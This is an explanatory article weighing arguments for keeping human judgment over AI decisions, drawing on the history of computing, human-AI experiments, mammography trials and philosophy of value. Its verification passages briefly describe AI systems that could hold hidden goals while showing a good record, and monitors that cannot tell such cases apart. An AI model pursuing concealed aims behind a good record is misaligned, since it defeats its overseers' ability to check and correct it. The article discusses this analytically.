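# Does human judgment remain necessary as AI grows more capable? The arguments and their critics

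## What is claimed when people say human judgment remains necessary

In debates about the ethics and governance of artificial intelligence (AI), people who say human judgment remains necessary claim that humans must keep deciding which goals to pursue, which options to take and when to stop, however capable AI systems become. Judgment here means deciding what to value, choose or accept when the facts and forecasts don't settle the question. For example, a planner may know that a new road would save each commuter nine minutes a day and that forty families would lose their houses, and still have to judge whether to build it.

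Computer scientists began to argue over whether human judgment remains necessary around 1960, when a program that learned to play checkers well was still a novelty. As of late 2026, AI systems outperform the people who instruct them at more and more tasks, and companies run them as agents that act for hours with little supervision. Institutions are therefore now settling which decisions people make and which AI systems make. Executives of the leading AI companies disagree publicly, as they did in November 2026, about whether people should ever hand decision-making power to superintelligent systems.

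The claim that human judgment remains necessary is hard to assess as stated. People make it in the same words but for different reasons, and evidence that would refute one reason may not affect another.

### Capability and authority

Capability is how well a system performs tasks, as measured by its results. Decision-making authority is the recognised standing to settle a question, so that others act on the answer. Suppose a doctor knows better than anyone else which operation will cure a competent adult patient. The patient has good reason to listen, but still has the authority to refuse, and does not have to show that the doctor is mistaken. A doctor who operated anyway would wrong the patient, even if the operation went perfectly.

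The example shows only that capability does not automatically bring authority. It leaves open whether an AI system should ever have authority, and it may not apply to interest rates or power grids, which don't belong to anyone in particular the way a patient's body belongs to the patient. Even in medicine, doctors treat unconscious patients without asking them.

A system's principal is the person or institution entitled to set and revise the goal the system serves. If a program plans a patient's treatment, the patient is still the principal, even if the program is more capable than anyone involved.

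### Delegation, handover and authority on paper

Delegation means letting a system decide within limits that the person delegating can change or withdraw. Handover means giving AI systems authority that people cannot readily take back or no longer exercise. A hospital that lets a program schedule its operating theatres has delegated the work, as long as a manager can overrule the schedule or go back to the old method. If the staff who knew the old method then retire, and the pharmacy and blood bank build their own software around the program's output, the hospital has handed scheduling over, even though no manager decided to do so and the contract has not changed.

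The managers of such a hospital keep nominal authority, meaning authority on paper. To have effective authority, they would also need the information, time and power to refuse. The mathematician Norbert Wiener explained early on how people can lose effective authority while keeping nominal authority. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he observed that machines may be open to human criticism in theory, but that the criticism may come too late to matter because people may not understand what a machine did until long after it has finished. He compared this to a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react.

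Lack of information, as well as speed, makes human control difficult. Wiener also described patients with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work normally but who cannot stand up because they get no sensation of where their limbs are. A person who can switch off a machine but has no information about its effects is in a similar position. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output can stop the line at any moment, but may still go bankrupt because he learns six months too late that the bottles are not selling. Formal command over a cleverer subordinate does not guarantee much control either. Wiener thought that many Greek philosophers enslaved by less intelligent Romans must have directed their masters' actions more than they obeyed their masters' wishes.

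### Five arguments for keeping the decision with people

Five arguments lie behind most versions of the claim, and progress in AI affects them differently.

| Argument | Why people must decide | What happens as capability grows |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Human involvement makes decisions better | Weakens, and fails for any task that the system does better alone than with a person's help |
| Verification | Nobody can confirm what a system is aiming at, so people must keep the last word | Lasts as long as nobody can check the systems; good results alone do not end it |
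| Source of standards | The standard for a good decision has to come from people | Does not rest on human superiority; a more capable system is better at meeting a standard, which someone still has to supply |
| Right to decide | People are entitled to decide matters that are theirs, even if they decide worse | Does not rest on human superiority; it already grants that the system may decide better |
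| Responsibility | Some decisions require a person who can answer for them | Does not rest on human superiority; a good record gives nobody a person to hold to account |

One way to find out which argument someone relies on is to ask whether they would let a system decide a certain kind of case if it did so better than any person, assisted or not, and inspectors had confirmed its goals. Someone who says yes was relying on accuracy or verification, while someone who still objects needs a reason that does not depend on the machine's mistakes.

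Accuracy and verification are easy to confuse because both concern what might go wrong. An excellent record is good evidence of how a system performs in the kinds of situation it has already faced. It is weaker evidence of the system's aims, because a system with a different goal could produce the same record as long as both goals required the same actions. Greater capability therefore does not remove the need for checking and may make checking harder, though a reliable way to inspect a system's aims would remove that need.

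The arguments also differ on which human should judge. If the aim is accuracy, that human should be whoever catches the most errors, perhaps a specialist with no connection to the case. The right to decide belongs to the person whose matter it is, even if that person forecasts poorly. If the aim is responsibility, that human should be someone whom others can question and, if necessary, dismiss. A law that required "a human" to approve each decision, without specifying which one, could easily meet the requirements of one argument but not the others.

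### Wiener and Samuel

Wiener's article began as a lecture in December 1959, and *Science* printed it the following May. He opened by rejecting the common opinion that a machine can produce only what people have put into it, and that people can therefore always step in and change its course. He cited learning programs developed at IBM to play checkers, which could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Such a program went back over the record of past games and adjusted the weight it gave to features of a position, and the programmer lost any effective understanding of many of the steps that led to a move.

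Wiener warned that if a machine acts too fast and too irrevocably for people to gather the data they would need to intervene, they had better be sure before starting it that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He illustrated the danger with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. He also imagined a machine that learns from war games how to conduct a nuclear war. If the rules for victory in the games differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points even if the country does not survive.

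This is an early form of the verification argument. Wiener worried chiefly that people would state the wrong purpose, whereas later writers also worry about unstated purposes that arise in training. He also relied on the source-of-standards argument without defending it, since the purpose that counts in his warning is the one "we really desire". He put little weight on accuracy. He thought the brain would for a long time do better than the machine at some level of reasoning, but that this level might keep moving upwards.

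Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, answered in *Science* that September. According to the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* gives a version in which Samuel contradicts Wiener by name. Samuel was rejecting the premise of the verification argument, since a machine with only the programmer's aims has no foreign aims to look for.

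Wiener's examples already contained an answer to Samuel's objection. The bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked, but he asked for something other than what he wanted, and the machinery's lack of will does not help him. Samuel's allowance for "subsidiary" intentions concedes more than he seems to have meant, because a programmer may lose track of a long chain of derived aims. His claim that a machine can do nothing until someone has instructed it how to proceed is also dated, since developers now train AI systems on examples instead of writing out the steps.

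Samuel was willing to leave some decisions to machines. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote of problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines". His confidence lasted, and in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, a much later commentary on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called the fears of Wiener's last years "largely unjustified". The commentary also shows how an accuracy argument can weaken as computers improve. By Samuel's account, Wiener was calm about automation in 1952 partly because he believed that computers would always be severely limited compared with the human brain. But storing and processing information, which Wiener had thought beyond computers, became their main use, and by 1960 he no longer took comfort from such limits.

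### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Others looked for a human trait that machines could not match. The historian Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, notes that American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. He argues that over the 1960s writers came to see emotion and feeling, rather than intelligence, as the essence of being human. An accuracy argument invites this sort of retreat because its defenders need a new ability to point to whenever machines master the old one.

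Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, belongs partly to this movement. In 1966 he published ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist by turning a user's statements back into questions. He was disturbed when his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation*. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarizes the book's central distinction as one between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computational activity that people can eventually program, while choice is the product of judgment, which takes in things that calculation leaves out, such as emotions. Weizenbaum reserved the choice of criteria for people, which is the source-of-standards argument. For example, a program can decide which of two bids is cheaper once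 someone has chosen price as the criterion.

He did not keep to this consistently. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I* quotes the book as saying that because there is currently no way to make computers wise, people should not now give them "tasks that demand wisdom". This is an argument about accuracy, and it would no longer apply if a computer became wise.

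Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, a computer scientist at Stanford, reduced the book to an informal argument:

- It is wrong to cause others to treat people as less than "whole persons".
- Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore whatever in human experience language cannot describe.
- Therefore it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy for them.

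The premise about understanding is about what machines can do, so better machines could prove it false. The premise about whole persons is moral, and Buchanan found it less simple than Weizenbaum supposed, since people want officials to treat them as anonymous in an election. He also saw that an extreme version of the view would rank the worst human decision-makers above the best programs.

Weizenbaum also argued in the book that managers, physicians and other decision-makers do not feel responsible for a complex program's decisions when no one understands the basis for them. Buchanan drew from this a criterion for competence, which works equally well as a criterion for effective authority. A competent manager understands the basis for the program's decisions and remains both able and willing to override it. The willingness requirement adds to Wiener's account, because a manager who has all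 the facts and plenty of time but has stopped disagreeing with the program has only formal authority.

John McCarthy, who was also at Stanford and had coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote the hostile review. In a draft of March 1976, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum used computing to argue that the scientific view of the world is morally wrong, and that he made extreme statements he later contradicted. McCarthy also read the book as denying that computers could ever reason as powerfully as humans. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied that he had written the opposite, that he saw no way to limit the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. He argued that because a computer learns about the world through a different history from a person's, its intelligence must stay "alien" to a certain range of human affairs.

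Psychotherapy was the test case. Weizenbaum opposed machine therapy, even if someone could point to "cures", because he feared it would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. This objection does not fit neatly into any of the five arguments. It is closest to the right to decide, because it concerns how people ought to treat one another more than how well the treatment works, but Weizenbaum did not frame it as an entitlement.

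Within days, McCarthy (1976) disputed the premise about understanding in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*. He pointed out that people who are both deaf and blind can develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's, so unusual experience need not prevent understanding. Where a computer program had produced bad policy, he blamed the wrong assumptions someone had put into it, not rationality. He proposed a debate on whether it is immoral to try to write a program that gives psychiatric treatment, "assuming the precautions customary in medicine for testing efficacy and side-effects". The proviso suggests he expected test results to settle most of the matter.

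In the same reply, however, McCarthy came closer to Weizenbaum than either man acknowledged. Weizenbaum had remarked that prefrontal lobotomy "cures" certain disorders but does terrible harm. McCarthy preferred to say that it does not cure people at all if it destroys essential parts of their personalities. But somebody must decide what a cure has to preserve before anyone can deny that an operation that removes the symptoms is a cure, or begin a trial of its efficacy. McCarthy's attack therefore applied to the accuracy argument. It did not address the responsibility argument, and it left largely intact the source-of-standards argument, which the philosopher James Moor treated more carefully in 1979.

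Weizenbaum and McCarthy also disagreed indirectly about authority. Weizenbaum called his book an attack on "the dogmatic coupling of reason to power", and McCarthy answered that he did not understand the phrase. A plausible reading is that being able to work out an answer does not give anyone the authority to impose it. McCarthy also worried about who decides, because he thought that the movement for assessing new technologies wanted the power to approve scientific work and that Weizenbaum was helping it.

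Ten years later, McCarthy (1986), in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, still set no limit on machine understanding. He wrote that a program might one day learn more about humans than humans know, though he called his expectation that AI would succeed in this "just an opinion". He expected excessive trust in a program to be "rudely corrected", as overconfidence generally is, but Wiener had warned of cases where the correction comes too late.

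## Whether human review still improves the decisions of a more capable system

The accuracy argument, that human involvement makes decisions better, is the easiest of the five to test, because researchers can compare how a system performs alone with how it performs when a person can overrule it. These comparisons also matter to people who want to hand some decisions to AI, because their case depends on human involvement not improving those decisions.

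### The case for letting the system decide

The case for handing over on grounds of better results has three premises:

- The system decides better than people do, by a standard people already accept, such as the number of deaths on the road.
- Letting a person overrule the system makes the results worse than leaving it alone.
- Lives depend on the results, and it is wrong to choose a procedure that costs more lives unless there is a strong reason for it.

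If all three are true and nobody can supply such a reason, insisting on a human veto is wrong.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has come close to this view. In a *New York Times* interview in February 2026, he said of "life-critical" decisions that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, but added that society would need time to adapt. *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) describes the thinking behind such remarks as the belief that once AI has proved better than people at curing diseases or averting disasters, those who insist on keeping control are being irrational and perhaps unethical. Supporters argue, for example, that if statistics show self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, people should drive little or not at all.

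Amodei has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. The day after Mills's article appeared, Amodei wrote that society should never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. He did not address his February remark. The two positions are compatible, since someone can think accuracy should determine who reads a scan but not who governs a country.

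The premise that systems decide better than people has long-standing support. In *Predictive AI is Terrible (just not as terrible as humans)*, the psychologist Michael Inzlicht argues that decades of research show simple scoring rules outperforming holistic human judgment in tasks such as hiring, and that critics should compare an algorithm with present practice, not perfection. Present practice can be poor. In Canada, which received more than 260,000 asylum claims in 2023, applicants wait about four years for a decision.

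But a system can predict well and still fail by the standard people care about. One American health-care algorithm used patients' past medical costs to estimate how ill they were. Hospitals spend less on Black patients than on other patients who are equally ill, so the algorithm selected too few Black patients for extra care. Inzlicht thinks this case favours algorithms, because researchers could find and remove the bias, which is hard to do with a biased official. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the correction was only simulated. In the simulation, it raised the share of Black patients among those selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

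### How a reviewer can add errors

A human reviewer with a veto can correct a system's bad answers, but will sometimes overturn a correct one because the reviewer does not know in advance which answers are bad.

Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions and gets 2% of them wrong. A reviewer checks every answer, catches half the errors and wrongly overturns 3% of the correct answers. Out of 10,000 answers, the reviewer corrects 100 wrong ones and overturns 294 correct ones, so the error rate rises from 2% to 3.94%. If the same reviewer checks a system that gets 20% of its answers wrong, the error rate falls to 12.4%.

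| System's error rate | Errors before review, per 10,000 | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 100 | 294 | 394 |
| 5.7% | 566 | 283 | 283 | 566 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,000 | 240 | 1,240 |

In general, if the system errs at rate *e*, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *f* of its correct answers, the error rate after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review therefore helps only if *e* is greater than *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is about 5.7% for this reviewer. As the system improves, the reviewer must overturn a smaller share of correct answers for review to help. At an error rate of 2%, a reviewer who catches half the errors must overturn no more than about one correct answer in 98. At 0.1%, the limit is about one in 2,000.

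The example treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. At the 2% rate, review would still be worthwhile if each error corrected would have done at least three times as much harm as each error added. The example also assumes that the reviewer checks every case. Suppose instead that the system can flag a doubtful 5% of cases that contain half of its errors. The error rate among those cases is 20%, and reviewing only them lowers the overall error rate from 2% to 1.62%, whereas the same reviewer would raise it by checking every case.

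### Experiments on people and AI working together

Real reviewers' results follow a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

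People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The loss appeared in tasks where participants chose among fixed options (g = −0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.19), but so few results came from such tasks that the gain could be due to chance.

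The relative skill of the person and the AI made a larger difference. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (effect size 0.46), and where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance (−0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results mostly measure the effect of letting a person override the AI.

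One set of experiments in the sample used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In sorting fake hotel reviews from real ones, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. This hypothesis would explain why the people judging hotel reviews could not overrule the AI effectively.

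Those experiments mostly predate generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) followed up in *AutoAnalysis*, including only generative systems and using AI agents to search for, read and code the studies. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever performed better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Removing outlying experiments shrank that loss to −0.20. AI alone outperformed people alone mainly on decision tasks, and the two did about equally well on creation tasks.

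Only 54 experiments, with 171 results, could show whether a human and an AI together beat the better of the two working alone, because most researchers never measured the AI alone. Choosing the better one after seeing the scores also gives it a slight advantage over the combination when the human and the AI score about the same. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated analysis. A second AI system audited samples of the same size and agreed with 83% of the decisions about which papers to include after a full reading. The results varied widely between experiments, so the average does not predict what will happen in a particular hospital or office.

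The combination did better where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. The analysis cannot show that this division caused the improvement, but the association fits the worked example, in which the result depends heavily on which cases the person handles.

Medicine offers a clear example of an AI model's skill not carrying over to its users. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Half of the physicians had access to GPT-4, a model now several generations old. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without access, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers proposed that physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but did not test either explanation.

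### Chess

For some years after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, a person and a computer together could still outplay a computer alone. In 2005, two amateurs using several ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their advantage was knowing which program to consult and when to distrust it.

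That advantage faded as the programs improved. The best ones now play so much better than any human champion that someone who overrules them in an ordinary timed game will usually weaken their play. In the terms of the worked example, the programs' error rate fell, and the share of errors that a person could catch probably fell too, because the remaining errors were too deep for people to see.

Chess is an unusually favourable example for those who argue for handing decisions over to AI. The whole position is visible, the rules do not change, programs can practise on millions of games, and everyone agrees who won. In medicine, by contrast, a physician may never learn whether a patient sent home was ill, and patients differ from one hospital to the next. Chess therefore shows that human help can stop improving a program's play, but it is a poor guide to how soon this will happen in other fields.

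### Breast screening

Some of the largest trials of AI in life-or-death decisions are in mammography. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, an AI system scored each examination for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

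Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Cancers found between screenings were somewhat rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76, but the difference could be due to chance. Sánchez notes that radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The trial shows that radiologists with AI do better than radiologists without it. It had no arm in which the AI decided alone, so it cannot show whether the remaining radiologists improved on the AI's decisions or made them worse. In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, Gommers says the study does not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still read every examination.

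*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a veto. The researchers used the past records of about 45,600 women screened at two London centres and replaced the second human reader with an AI system. A pair of readers made the final decision when the AI and the first reader disagreed. At one centre, a pair also decided when both wanted to recall the woman for further tests. Because the records covered 39 months, the researchers could count cancers that were found only later.

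Recalling every woman flagged by either the first reader or the AI would have caught 65.4% of these cancers and cleared 88.2% of healthy women. After the pairs had decided whom to recall, the procedure caught 49.2% and cleared 96.8%. The human decision therefore spared about 3,900 healthy women a recall but missed about 117 more cancers. It cut the overall error rate from about 12% to 4%, roughly what the worked example suggests for a procedure that errs so often. But that rate counts all errors equally, so it doesn't show whether this was an improvement, which depends on whether one missed cancer is worse than about 33 needless recalls.

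The readers overruled 93 cancers that the AI had correctly recalled. The original screening had also missed 80 of these, which were found between screenings or at the next round three years later. These cases seem to be strong evidence against letting readers overrule the AI, though the readers had some reason for their decisions. Experts had marked the cancer's location in 84 of the cases, and the AI had pointed to the wrong place in 36 of those. A reader who finds nothing at the spot the AI marked has been given little reason to recall the woman, even if she has cancer.

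Other studies have tested AI with less human involvement, or none:

- In a Swedish trial called ScreenTrustCAD, AI as the only reader found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists did, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.04, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.
- In a trial that *Nature Medicine* published in March 2026, no radiologist read the examinations that the AI classed as low-risk. Radiologists read about a third of the total, writes Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but recalls rose by 14.8%, according to the abstract on Cancer.fr.
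- An AI system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, worked without a specialist checking its readings. In a trial with 900 people it detected 87.2% of cases, cleared 90.7% of people without the disease and met the targets set in advance, as Sánchez reports.

These results support letting AI decide alone in some screening, especially where it can identify a large group of people at low risk, but they do not yet show that a human veto makes mammography worse overall.

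### Automation bias and loss of practice

In the worked example, the reviewer's skill is the same for every system, but in practice, working with a good system changes how people review. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it, lowers the share of errors that a reviewer catches.

Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the right rating for 82.3% of mammograms when the suggestion was correct and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

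The very experienced readers thus caught nearly half of the errors, like the reviewer in the example, but also departed from about 18% of the correct suggestions. At those rates, their review would reduce a system's errors only if the system erred in more than about 28% of cases. The 28% figure is not an estimate for a real clinic, because the readings had no consequences for patients, the suggestions were wrong far more often than a marketed product's would be, and the radiologists used a graded scale, on which experts often differ by a step.

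A system can also mislead reviewers by failing to flag a problem. In another study that Sánchez reviews, ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Training does not guarantee protection against AI errors, since 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI still reasoned less accurately when a model gave them wrong advice. That trial had no untrained group, however, so it could not measure whether the course helped. In a further experiment, the same bad advice did about as much harm when physicians believed that it came from a human expert, so the problem is not specific to AI.

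People may also lose the skill that review requires. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates one of the "ironies of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: automation gives operators fewer chances to practise and leaves them the hardest exceptions. For instance, a pilot who seldom flies by hand must take over when the autopilot cannot handle the conditions.

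Evidence that using AI weakens doctors' unaided skills is still limited. Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland had performed without AI. The endoscopists found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% in the three months after. Sánchez treats the drop as an early signal, because a change in patients or in the season could also explain it.

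The amount of work to check is growing too. Li and colleagues cite Google's report that AI generates 75% of the company's new code and engineers approve it. An engineer who approves more code in the same working day has less time for each change, and so may catch a smaller share of the errors even without becoming less skilled.

### Decisions that still benefit from review

The accuracy argument still applies to tasks that people do better than the available systems, and to tasks where people can tell which of a system's answers to distrust, as with the pictures of birds. Both groups are shrinking as AI improves. The argument also applies to cases that a system can flag as doubtful, if the reviewer does better on them than the system does.

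A reviewer who is less skilled than the system can also help by knowing something that it does not. Li and colleagues give the example of an invented reference in a bibliography, which can look exactly like a real one. Reading the paper more carefully won't expose it, so someone has to look the reference up. They prove more generally that if two situations leave identical records but call for different verdicts, a monitor that reads only the record must get one of them wrong, and adding more monitors that read the same record does not help. A nurse who has seen a patient stumble in the corridor may rightly overrule a system that has only the laboratory results. This advantage disappears once the system receives the same information and can use it as well as the nurse can. Li and colleagues accept that institutions can automate such checks after validating them.

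Some failures are visible only across many cases. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false, as Sánchez reports. Clinicians who saw one alert at a time could not have noticed these error rates. An accurate system can also perform worse when conditions change. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that Google's mammography system detected 54.1% of cancers in past records, against 43.7% for the first human reader. But when the researchers ran it at 12 working sites, the data differed enough from those records that they had to reset its thresholds. Institutions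 therefore have reason to audit outcomes across many cases for accuracy, even where letting a clinician overrule individual decisions would not improve it.

The case for handing over is therefore strong only for the class of decisions where people agree on what counts as a good result, researchers have measured the system alone under working conditions, and those measurements show that a human veto makes things worse. Amodei's category of life-critical cases does not match this class. Some life-critical decisions, such as reading low-risk scans, are frequent and well measured, while others, such as responding to a new epidemic, are so rare that there is no record to go by. High stakes increase the harm from a needless veto, but also the harm from mistakenly removing one. Where a veto does lower accuracy, a law that requires human oversight of every decision needs a justification other than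 accuracy.

Taking people out of routine decisions leaves them less able to step in when a system fails. Sánchez proposes that hospitals track how often clinicians disagree with their systems and regularly test how well clinicians perform without them. Nobody has yet shown that either measure makes patients safer.

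## Why greater capability does not settle which goals to pursue

Nobody can measure accuracy without a standard for what counts as a good result. In the London breast-screening records, for example, the counts of missed cancers and needless recalls could not settle whether the human readers had improved the screening. The source-of-standards argument starts from this need for a standard. It has three premises:

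- A decision is better or worse only by some standard.
- Greater capability makes a system better at meeting a standard, but does not supply one.
- If a system is to serve people, its standard has to come from them.

The argument's conclusion is that people must keep setting the goals of AI systems, however capable the systems become. Most of the supporting literature defends the claim that capability does not supply a standard for choosing goals. The further claim that this standard has to come from people needs its own defence.

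### Prediction and judgment

In *Prediction Machines*, the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) distinguish prediction, which estimates what will happen, from judgment, which they define as working out how much each outcome is worth. They point out that knowing the chance of rain does not help someone decide whether to carry an umbrella unless she also knows how much she likes staying dry and how much she hates carrying one.

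Suppose someone is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The chance of rain is *p*, getting wet is as bad as *w*, and carrying the umbrella is a nuisance of size *c*. She should carry it if *p* × *w* is greater than *c*. A better forecast improves her estimate of *p*, but gives her no information about *w* or *c*. Even if rain is certain, she has to compare *w* with *c*, and two people with the same perfect forecast can reasonably choose differently.

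Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, turn this into a model. Decision theory usually assumes that people already know what each action would be worth to them in each situation. The model drops that assumption. A person chooses between a safe action, which is worth *S* whatever happens, and a risky one, which is worth either *R* or *r*, where *R* > *S* > *r*. The world may be in one of two states, with probabilities μ and 1 − μ. She has not yet worked out what the risky action would be worth in either state, and gives it a chance *v* of being worth *R*. In each state, then, it is worth *A* = *vR* + (1 − *v*)*r* to her on average. She takes the safe action if

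μ*A* + (1 − μ)*A* ≤ *S*.

The left side equals *A* whatever μ is, so no forecast of the state, however good, can change her choice.

Suppose a patient can take a drug worth 5 to her or have an operation worth either 10 or −4, depending on how she would value her life afterward. Her disease has two forms, and she has not thought through what the operation would mean for her in either. If she gives each value an even chance, the operation is worth 3 on average, so she takes the drug. A test that identifies the form with certainty does not change that average. The test becomes useful only once she has worked out that the operation would be worth 10 to her with one form and −4 with the other.

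Better prediction removes some questions of value. Agrawal and colleagues describe a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment. If the bank is unsure whether the payment is fraudulent, it has to weigh the harm of refusing an honest customer against the harm of paying a thief, but it can skip that comparison if it knows for certain. Similarly, a perfect test for breast cancer would end the trade-off between missed cancers and needless recalls. It would still not settle whether a frail woman of 90 should have treatment for a slow-growing tumour.

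Agrawal and colleagues assume in their model, rather than show, that only people can exercise judgment. They write that "there is no current way" for an AI to work out a utility function that resides with humans. Their definition of judgment covers two tasks. The first is to work out how much an outcome is worth by a standard the person already holds, as when a bank that wants profit estimates how many customers it will lose by refusing legitimate payments. This is largely prediction, which machines are getting better at. *Inhuman Entrepreneurial Judgment and the Entrepreneur of the Gaps* (2026) argues that AI's supposed inability to show entrepreneurial judgment is a testable claim that events are now refuting. The second task, the only one that matters to the source-of-standards argument, is to choose the standard, such as how much profit the bank should give up to avoid humiliating honest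 customers at the till.

Better prediction does not always make human judgment more valuable, although *Prediction Machines* suggests that it does. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) show that the effect depends on what the judgment detects. Without good forecasts, a cautious person takes the safe action unless she spots a hidden opportunity in the risky one. With good forecasts, she takes the risky action more often, and judgment helps when it reveals a hidden cost. If she is equally good at spotting opportunities and costs, better prediction raises the value of her judgment only when the risky action could lose more than twice as much as it could gain, compared with the safe one.

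### Hume and Simon on the limits of reason

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume gave the classic argument that reason alone cannot choose ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, he held that reason discovers facts and finds means, while the impulse to act comes from the "passions", such as desires and feelings. Learning that A causes B does not move someone to act if they care about neither. In Hume's view, it is not even unreasonable to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

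David Hume noticed that moral writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. On the dominant twentieth-century reading, he meant that facts alone cannot establish what anyone ought to do. If that claim is true, an AI system that knew every fact about the world could not deduce from those facts which goals to pursue.

Other interpreters read Hume more narrowly. They think he meant that people need feelings of approval and disapproval to discover virtue and vice in the first place, but can then draw moral conclusions from facts about what causes those feelings. On this reading, a system with no feelings might reach correct moral conclusions if it knew enough about human feelings, though those feelings would still be what made the conclusions correct.

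Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel prize in economics and helped to found AI research, held a similar view. Spender (2024), in *Simon and Knight*, quotes him as writing in 1983 that reasoning can begin only with both values to achieve and facts about the world, and that any attempt to justify these by logic leads back to further assumed values and facts. Smus's reading notes on Simon's essays quote him as calling reason "wholly instrumental". Simon came to this view as a student, while studying how Milwaukee's city government divided scarce funds between competing aims. He realised that the officials' values determined what the facts meant for the decision.

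Simon's argument treats values and facts alike, as inputs that reason must get from elsewhere. But people don't have to supply an AI system with all its facts, because it can get them from sensors and databases. Similarly, reason's need for values does not by itself show that people must provide them.

### The orthogonality thesis

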